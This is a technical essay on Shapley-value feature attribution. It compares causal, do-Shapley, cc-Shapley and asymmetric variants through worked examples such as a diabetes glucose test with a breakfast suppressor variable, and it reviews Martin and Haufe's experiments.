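The causal values look sensible, since both symptoms count in favour of the infection and fever counts for more. So an anti-causal task does not by itself make causal Shapley values misleading. But if the graph has this shape, they add nothing to marginal values, which an analyst can compute without a model of how the features depend on one another. The usual objection still applies, that computing marginal values means evaluating the model on unlikely combinations of features.

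### Suppressors

Breakfast is a suppressor. It helps the prediction only by removing noise from another feature, and its link to the target runs through a collider, the glucose reading. Once we condition on that reading, breakfast and diabetes become competing explanations of it, so more of one makes the other less likely. Psychologists described such variables in 1941. According to Martin and Haufe, who define suppression by the collider, later definitions partly contradict one another.

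Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an even simpler case. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ be independent, and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. If both variables have mean zero and a case has $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$, then $x_1 = -3$. With only $X_1$ fixed, the average prediction is −3. With only $X_2$ fixed it is 0, because $X_1$ falls by as much as $X_2$ rises. The causal Shapley values are

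$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = -1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 + 3) = 2.$$

The feature that carries no information of its own gets a score of twice the prediction, and the informative feature gets a negative score. Haufe and colleagues point out that changing $X_2$ in the world would not change the model's output here. They conclude that such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature.

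In another of their examples, the target shifts only the first of two features, and the noise in the two is correlated. The best linear model then gives the second feature a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the first, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the second feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the first's, even though the target does not affect the second feature. If a hidden source of noise produces the correlation, neither feature influences the other, so causal Shapley values are again the marginal ones, which reflect this weight.

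Haufe and colleagues would rule out such scores by requiring that a feature get nonzero importance only if it is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. This is too strict as a general requirement. In the XOR example, each input on its own is independent of the output, but both inputs cause it and together they determine it. Causal Shapley values of ¼ each describe this better than two zeros. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues more modestly that features related to the target only in combination with others need a different interpretation from features with a direct statistical relationship to it.

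It is also unclear how much harm suppressors do in practice. Haufe and colleagues consider them widespread and mention lighting and weather in photographs, which a classifier may need to correct for. The 2021 paper cautions that the size of the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, so it recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

A causal graph at least lets us recognize suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) contrasts them with confounders and notes that explanation methods don't distinguish the two. Do-Shapley values can distinguish them, because a confounder has an arrow to the target and a suppressor of this sort has no directed path to it.

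### Whether zero is the wrong answer

The obvious defence of do-Shapley values is that zero is the correct importance for a feature that doesn't affect the target, if the question is what would change the target. Changing this patient's breakfast or the reading on the meter would not change whether the patient has diabetes. Jung and colleagues designed their causal irrelevance axiom to give such features zero importance. They also require $Y$ to come last in the causal order, so the glucose test lies outside their setting. Martin and Haufe say that do-Shapley values are not designed for anti-causal tasks, so their example limits the scope of the method without revealing an error in it.

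Parafita and colleagues drop the requirement that $Y$ come last and let features that don't cause it score zero. They also advise against using such features as model inputs, which may introduce spurious correlations or anti-causal effects. This advice is reasonable for a company that wants to predict the effects of its decisions, but a doctor testing for diabetes can't follow it, because it would exclude the glucose reading. It would also exclude the pixels from a digit recognizer.

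Effects of the disease can still get nonzero do-Shapley values if the target is the model's output instead of the disease itself. The glucose reading is a cause of that output, so its do-Shapley value rises from zero to 0.601. But this is just its causal Shapley value, and breakfast gets its negative causal Shapley value too.

One defence of that score is that it is true of the model. At a reading of 150, the model predicts diabetes with a probability of 0.999 after an average breakfast and 0.566 after a breakfast of 100 grams. The larger breakfast should lower the prediction, because a model that ignored breakfast would give this patient a 0.922 chance of diabetes and would be overconfident. The negative relevance, which Martin and Haufe call false, is false only as a statement about diabetes.

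Heskes and colleagues invite that misreading, however. They say in their introduction that causal Shapley values explain the total effect of features on the prediction, but write in their discussion that each contribution aims to estimate "the total effect of that feature on the target". These two effects may differ little when the features cause the target and the model is good. In the glucose test, the reading has zero total effect on the disease but a causal Shapley value of 0.601, so only the first description can be right.

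### Tasks with both causes and effects

When every do-Shapley value is zero, the analyst can at least see that something is missing. Most medical data also contain risk factors with nonzero values, so the problem is harder to notice. Suppose half the population has a risk factor, and the disease affects 30% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. For someone with the risk factor and a positive test, the probability of disease is $0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.794$, compared with 0.2 for the population.

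| Method | Risk factor | Test result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.124 | 0.471 | 0.594 |
| do-Shapley | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

The do-Shapley row looks like an ordinary explanation with one important and one unimportant feature. A reader can tell only from the total that the row explains a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect of the risk factor on the disease, and leaves out the evidence that brought the probability to 0.794. An analyst should therefore compare the total with the prediction before calling any feature unimportant. A hidden common cause or a poor model can also produce a large gap between the two, but here the gap comes entirely from the test.

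### Diagnosis, model checking and treatment

In diagnosis, the zeros are the more serious failing. A method that must give zero to every symptom and laboratory value is no use to a doctor who asks which findings point to diabetes, or to a researcher looking for markers of a disease. Causal Shapley values show that the glucose reading points to diabetes, giving it a score of 0.601. Breakfast's score of −0.185 is best read alongside it, as a correction to what the reading alone would suggest. Treating breakfast and the reading as a single player, with a score of 0.416, removes the misleading sign but no longer shows that the doctor should repeat the test on an empty stomach.

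Do-Shapley values of the real outcome don't help with checking a model, because their value function doesn't contain the model. A tester wants to know how the output responds to the inputs, so the negative score for breakfast is useful. Sarpong and Commey describe forcing a feature to a chosen value as "the natural quantity for debugging", assuming that the features can be set independently. Program inputs can be set this way, so the marginal value of −0.222, which equals the direct part of the causal value, describes the response more clearly than the causal total does.

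A tester can draw the wrong conclusion from a nonzero score. An expert who knows that one breakfast has no bearing on diabetes might reject the best possible model because it relies on breakfast. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the baseline, and age gets a nonzero score. If age is a protected attribute, the score may look like evidence of discrimination. But a model without age would tend to misclassify healthy older people as having the disease because their blood pressure is higher. The nonzero score correctly shows that the output depends on age at a given blood pressure, but not whether the model disadvantages people for their age or corrects for the effect of age on blood pressure.

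When the purpose is to choose a treatment, the do-Shapley zeros are correct, and causal Shapley values can do harm. A reader could take the score of 0.601 for glucose as a reason to lower the reading, and the negative score for carbohydrates as a reason to eat a larger breakfast. Lowering the reading would reduce the predicted risk but would not cure anyone. Eating a larger breakfast would not even reduce the predicted risk, because the reading would rise by exactly the amount the model allows for. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom may not affect the underlying condition, even though it changes the model's output. They call it irresponsible to apply recommendations derived from the model's output to the real outcome. They note that researchers have used explanations this way to look for possible treatments in intensive care, with a model that predicts which patients will die.

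Even a correct zero applies only to the outcome in the graph. High blood glucose is an effect of diabetes, but over the years it also damages blood vessels and nerves. The do-Shapley value of glucose is zero if $Y$ is whether the patient has diabetes today, but it can be nonzero if $Y$ is whether the patient will have kidney disease in ten years, since glucose is one of the causes of that disease. Before concluding from a zero that something can be left untreated, one has to check which outcome the analyst chose as $Y$, and at what time.

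## Attributions that keep effects of the target: cc-Shapley and its costs

A doctor who wants to know which findings point to diabetes needs a score that credits the glucose reading and gives nothing to breakfast. Do-Shapley values give nothing to either, and causal Shapley values give something to both. Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values instead, where "cc" stands for "causal context". They observe the feature they are scoring and intervene only on the coalition:

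$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(E[Y \mid x_j, do(x_S)] - E[Y \mid do(x_S)]\bigr).$$

For the patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates and has a reading of 150, scoring glucose with breakfast in the coalition means hypothetically giving every patient a 100-gram breakfast and then looking only at those whose reading is 150. Of these, 56.6% have diabetes, compared with 15% of all patients, so the reading is evidence of the disease. Scoring breakfast with glucose in the coalition means hypothetically making the meter show 150 for everyone and then looking only at those who ate 100 grams. Of these, 15% have diabetes, the same as among all patients, so the breakfast is not evidence of the disease.

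### Why intervening on a collider opens no path

Observing the glucose reading opens the path breakfast → glucose ← diabetes, but setting the reading deletes both arrows, so the path stays closed. The same holds for an effect of the collider, such as a file into which a nurse copies the reading. Seeing the number in the file opens the path, but replacing it with a chosen number does not.

If a feature in the coalition is the middle of a chain or a fork, observing it and intervening on it both block the path. So an intervention can close paths between the scored feature and the target but never open them. Martin and Haufe conclude that a feature d-separated from $Y$ in the causal graph contributes nothing to any coalition, so its cc-Shapley value is zero.

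They describe this as the statistical association property that Haufe and colleagues require. The two statements are equivalent only if the graph is faithful, meaning that the data have no independences except those the graph implies. XOR violates this condition, and for an output of 1 each input gets a cc-Shapley value of ¼.

Two lemmas replace some of the interventional terms with quantities that ordinary data can supply.

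- *Irrelevant coalition.* If no feature in $S$ influences $X_j$ or $Y$, intervening on $S$ changes nothing, and the term reduces to $E[Y \mid x_j] - E[Y]$.
- *Intervention equals observation.* If no unblocked back-door path leads from $S$ to $X_j$ or to $Y$, one can replace $do(x_S)$ with $x_S$ throughout.

The first lemma applies when breakfast is scored with glucose in the coalition, because the glucose reading influences neither breakfast nor the disease. The second applies when glucose is scored with breakfast in the coalition, because no arrow in the causal graph leads into breakfast.

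The second lemma also has an alternative condition for tasks in which no feature is an effect of the target. It rules out common causes of $S$ and $Y$ except $X_j$ itself, and this exception makes the lemma false as stated in the March 2026 preprint. The two-feature chain from season to temperature is a counterexample. Let the outcome be $Y = X_1 + 2X_2$ plus noise, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ as before. With temperature already in the coalition, season contributes $E[Y \mid x_1, do(x_2)] - E[Y \mid do(x_2)] = 8 - 6 = 2$. But $E[Y \mid x_2] = 7.5$, because a warm day is evidence about the season, so replacing the intervention with an observation gives $8 - 7.5 = 0.5$. The replacement is valid in the first expectation, where $x_1$ is known, but not in the second.

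### What happens to efficiency

For the breakfast patient, the four terms are:

| Scored feature | Coalition | Without the feature | With the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | None | 0.150 | 0.922 | 0.772 |
| Glucose | Breakfast | 0.150 | 0.566 | 0.416 |
| Breakfast | None | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Breakfast | Glucose | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley values are therefore 0.594 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. (Martin and Haufe also print a rounded formula for the second row, which would give 0.60 instead of 0.566.) Glucose keeps its conditional Shapley value, while breakfast loses its conditional value of −0.178. The scores therefore add up to 0.178 more than the prediction's actual rise of 0.416.

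Ordinary Shapley values add up because each step in an order starts where the previous one ended. In cc-Shapley, a step can start from a different value. When glucose comes first, it raises the chance of diabetes to 0.922, but the step for breakfast then starts from 0.150, because it treats the glucose reading as set by the experimenter, and a reading set that way carries no information about the disease. No value function $v(S)$ can represent this, since the expectation depends on which feature is being scored as well as on which features are known. Martin and Haufe accept the loss of additivity. In their terms, the scored "player" has an advantage over the others because it can use non-causal association.

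Adding and subtracting $E[Y \mid do(x_j, x_S)]$ in each term shows how large this advantage is. With $w(S)$ for the Shapley weights,

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \phi_{do}(X_j) + \sum_S w(S)\,\bigl(E[Y \mid x_j, do(x_S)] - E[Y \mid do(x_j, x_S)]\bigr).$$

A cc-Shapley value is thus the do-Shapley value plus the average difference between observing the feature and setting it. The do-Shapley values sum to $E[Y \mid do(x)] - E[Y]$, but the average differences have no fixed total.

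In the earlier task with a risk factor and a test for a disease, the risk factor gets 0.100, all of it influence, and the positive test gets 0.493, all of it evidence. Their total of 0.593 happens to nearly match the 0.594 rise in the probability of disease. In other cases the total can be far from the change in probability, so a user can't check the total against the prediction or say that a feature accounts for 40% of the prediction.

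The second part of the formula includes association through common causes, which do-Shapley values were designed to remove. In the streaming example, product need is a common cause of bug reports and renewal. For a customer who needs the product and has reported a bug, the scores are:

| Method | Bug report | Product need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
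| cc-Shapley | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The bug report gets a score of 0.06 because, taken alone, it is a sign of a loyal customer. A manager who read this score as a reason to encourage bug reports would make the mistake Dillon and colleagues warned about. Martin and Haufe offer the method for finding features that are informative about a target, but it can't be used to choose what to change.

It also can't show what a particular model does. The formula contains $Y$ and no trained model, so breakfast gets zero even though the best predictor relies on it. Martin and Haufe write that the model's output can be the target instead, either as a stand-in for $Y$ or as a new variable in the graph with an arrow from every input. In the second version, breakfast, the suppressor, gets a nonzero score again because the output depends on it directly, so it is no longer d-separated from the target. With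 the reading set to 150, the average output is 0.936 overall and 0.566 for those who ate 100 grams. Half the difference is −0.185, the same as breakfast's causal Shapley value.

### Computing the values

To compute $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ for a do-Shapley value, one can run an SCM with the coalition fixed and average the outcomes. The expectation $E[Y \mid x_j, do(x_S)]$ is harder, because one has to intervene first and then select the cases with the right value of $X_j$. Martin and Haufe fit prediction models to simulated data instead:

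1. Draw values for the features in $S$ from their joint distribution in the SCM.
2. Replace the equations of these features with the drawn values and run the other equations. In the resulting data, nothing else influences the features in $S$.
3. Train one model to predict $Y$ from $S$ and another to predict $Y$ from $S$ and $X_j$.
4. Evaluate both models for the case in question and subtract the first prediction from the second.

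Intervening on $S$ cuts its links to its causes, so the distribution in step 1 doesn't affect the answer as long as it covers the needed values. Martin and Haufe also tried drawing each feature in $S$ independently and got practically indistinguishable results.

The procedure needs a separate training run for each pair of a feature and a coalition that excludes it. Seven features make 448 such pairs, and 20 features make more than ten million. Martin and Haufe say that the method doesn't scale in this form and leave approximations to others.

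The analyst also needs an SCM that includes the target and its effects, without hidden confounders, whereas causal Shapley values need only a partial order of the features. One could try to learn the graph from data. Roos et al. (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, do this for causal Shapley values by learning a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. In most of their settings, even a wrongly learned class gave explanations that were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal and conditional values were. Nobody seems to have run the same test for cc-Shapley values, which also depend on the arrows around the target.

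Interventions can also create impossible cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which an applicant fails a credit check only if the lender runs one and the applicant's credit is bad. Setting "check failed" by intervention produces applicants with good credit and a failed check. If the model has no prediction for them, all the attributions based on intervention are undefined for that case. cc-Shapley values would also be undefined if the outcome depended on both features, because $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ averages over the same impossible applicants.

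### Three experiments

Martin and Haufe's first experiment tests the mechanism, not complete cc-Shapley values. They generated 3,000 random linear SCMs, each with eight features and a target, and drew 30,000 rows from each. For one feature in each SCM, they compared its regression coefficient for predicting the target when it was used alone, when a second feature was observed, and when that second feature was set by intervention.

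In the suppressor example of Haufe and colleagues, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, the coefficient of $X_2$ is 0 when $X_2$ is the only feature, 1 when one also observes $X_1$, and 0 again when one sets $X_1$ by intervention.

Success in the simulation meant finding the same pattern. Where the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its single-feature value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. This follows from the theory, so the simulation mainly confirms that the estimates behave as they should. According to the main text, DirectLiNGAM learned the causal graphs from the data. This algorithm assumes linear equations and non-normal noise, both of which the simulation supplied. But the appendix describes the intervention as a change to the equations that generated the data, so it isn't clear how much the results depended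 on the learned graphs.

The second experiment is also about diabetes but leaves out breakfast. A higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise the average blood sugar and the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe wrote the equations themselves, so they knew that a high BMI should count towards the disease. It received a negative conditional Shapley value but a positive cc-Shapley value.

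The negative score again comes from competition between explanations. The published equations imply that, at an average sugar level of 18 in the simulation's units, a patient with a BMI of 25 almost certainly has diabetes and one with a BMI of 35 almost certainly doesn't. At the higher BMI, body weight alone accounts for the sugar level.

This is a clear failure of conditional values for anyone who wants to know how BMI relates to diabetes. It is weaker evidence for cc-Shapley values, because two simpler methods, the single-feature score and the do-Shapley value, would also have corrected the sign. Neither of the other two features influences BMI or the disease, so by the first lemma the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its single-feature score, as Martin and Haufe show. For a BMI of 35, that is $0.269 - 0.129 = 0.140$. The do-Shapley value is also 0.140, because BMI is the only cause of diabetes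 in the graph and nothing confounds the two.

The third experiment uses measurements of signalling proteins in cells, which Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 together with a causal graph. Martin and Haufe took eight proteins, sorted each concentration into three levels, and chose the protein PKA as the target. They fitted a classifier to predict each protein from its parents in the graph, then computed the attributions on data sampled from the fitted SCM, so the scores describe simulated cells.

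For the protein Jnk, the conditional and cc-Shapley values both looked much like the single-feature scores. For PKC, higher concentrations were associated with slightly higher PKA in the single-feature analysis. The cc-Shapley values kept this slight positive relation, but the conditional values were mixed or even negative. The conditional values for P38 were also negative in some cells with high P38 levels, and the cc-Shapley values again stayed closer to the single-feature scores.

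Nobody knows the true attributions, so success here means agreement with the single-feature analysis. Collider bias is a plausible explanation of the disagreement, since colliders link PKC and P38 to PKA in the graph, but a real interaction between proteins could also make conditional and single-feature scores differ. Experimenters had manipulated a protein in some of the recorded cells, and these cells would have allowed a partial check by estimating $E[Y \mid x_j, do(x_k)]$ directly for the manipulated protein $k$. Martin and Haufe used these data to fit the SCM but do not report this check.

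None of the three experiments uses a criterion on which cc-Shapley values could do better than scoring each feature alone. Justifying the more demanding method therefore requires examples in which single-feature scores fail.

### Scoring each feature alone

The single-feature score, $E[Y \mid x_j] - E[Y]$, needs no causal graph or coalitions. Collider bias can't affect it because it conditions only on $x_j$. Martin and Haufe reject it as insufficient because it misses interactions. In their example, $Y = X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They state that both single-feature scores are zero.

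That is wrong. If $X_1 = 1$, the expected product is ½, compared with ¼ overall, so the score is ¼. If $X_1 = 0$, the score is −¼. The claim would be right if the features took the values −1 and 1, because the expected product would then be zero for either value of $X_1$. It would also be right if XOR replaced the product.

| Case with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ | Single-feature scores | cc-Shapley values | Rise in $Y$ |
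|---|---|---|---|
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Values −1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The argument still holds after the correction. Single-feature scores miss a third of the rise in the first row and all of it in the second.

In many anti-causal tasks, however, cc-Shapley values can't detect interactions either. If the target causes every feature and the features don't influence one another, the first lemma applies to every coalition, so cc-Shapley values equal single-feature scores. In the clinic example, both methods give fever 0.3 and cough 0.1 as signs of an infection. These scores add up to 0.4, but the two symptoms together raise the probability of infection by only 0.357.

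The overlap can be much larger. If 15% of patients have a disease and two tests detect it without error, a positive result on each test gets a cc-Shapley value of 0.85. The total of 1.70 is twice the rise in the probability of disease, and a third perfect test would add another 0.85. Ordinary Shapley values would divide the 0.85 among the tests. A researcher looking for markers of a disease may prefer the undivided scores, because a good marker doesn't become worse when somebody discovers another one. But when used to explain a single diagnosis, the undivided scores count the same evidence repeatedly.

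No reply to cc-Shapley seems to have been published between February 2026 and early December, although Martin and Haufe presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) addresses the underlying disagreement in general terms. It distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant", and breakfast is irrelevant under only some of them. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, and changing it doesn't change who has the disease. But it adds information once the glucose reading is known, the best model predicts worse without it, and that model's output depends on it. Breakfast's cc-Shapley value of zero agrees with the first two meanings. Raskutti and colleagues don't regard any single meaning as the correct one, and they advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same meaning.

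### Asymmetric values for the target

Asymmetric Shapley values are another option. They average only over feature orderings that place causes before effects. Frye and colleagues defined them for a model's prediction. Martin and Haufe show that if the model has learned $E[Y \mid X]$ exactly, replacing the prediction with $Y$ leaves all the values unchanged.

For the breakfast patient, the only valid order puts breakfast before glucose. Breakfast, the suppressor, gets $0.150 - 0.150 = 0$, and glucose, the effect of the target, gets $0.566 - 0.150 = 0.416$. These add up to the correct total. The calculation needs two ordinary prediction models and no interventions. Among the methods that Martin and Haufe compare with their own, only this one gives sensible answers here.

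The objection to asymmetric Shapley values concerns features that the target influences only through a mediator. Suppose an infection causes headaches only by causing fever. Keep the rates of infection and fever from the clinic example, and let headaches occur in 75% of patients with fever and 25% of those without. Knowing only that a patient has a headache raises the probability of infection from 0.50 to 0.65. But fever comes before headache in the causal order, and once fever is known, the headache adds no information about infection, so its asymmetric value is zero.

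If all the arrows were reversed, the headache variable would be the root cause, so it would come first and get 0.15. Martin and Haufe call this change in attribution inconsistent, because the two graphs can produce exactly the same data. The cc-Shapley value is 0.075 under both graphs because it always includes a term in which the feature stands alone.

The zero is defensible if one wants to know what the headache adds to the fever. It is unhelpful if the doctor wants a list of the signs of infection, since many symptoms lie behind others. One might try to recover the headache's credit by reversing the order and letting effects enter first. The table shows the results for the patient with breakfast and for a patient with both fever and headache:

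| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Fever | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 | 0.416 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, effects first | −0.356 | 0.772 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.075 |

Reversing the order gives the headache credit, but it also makes the score for breakfast negative again, at twice the size of the conditional score. So neither order works for both patients.

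In 2020, reviewers of the paper by Frye and colleagues raised a related question about how to order the features relative to one another. The paper's college admissions example puts department before gender, but its income example puts gender before everything it influences. One reviewer wrote that readers "don't know when or why to use either approach", and the meta-review listed the choice between causal and anti-causal order as an unaddressed concern. In anti-causal prediction, the target's position relative to the features also matters, and an order of the features alone leaves it out.

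In some applications the order of the features is clear. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) lets a patient's disease state enter a coalition only after the genes, which precede it. If the outcome comes after both, the genes get credit for what they contribute through the disease. If the target were an early stage of the disease, and the features were a later stage and its complications, the same rule would give the complications no credit whenever the later stage screened them off from the target.
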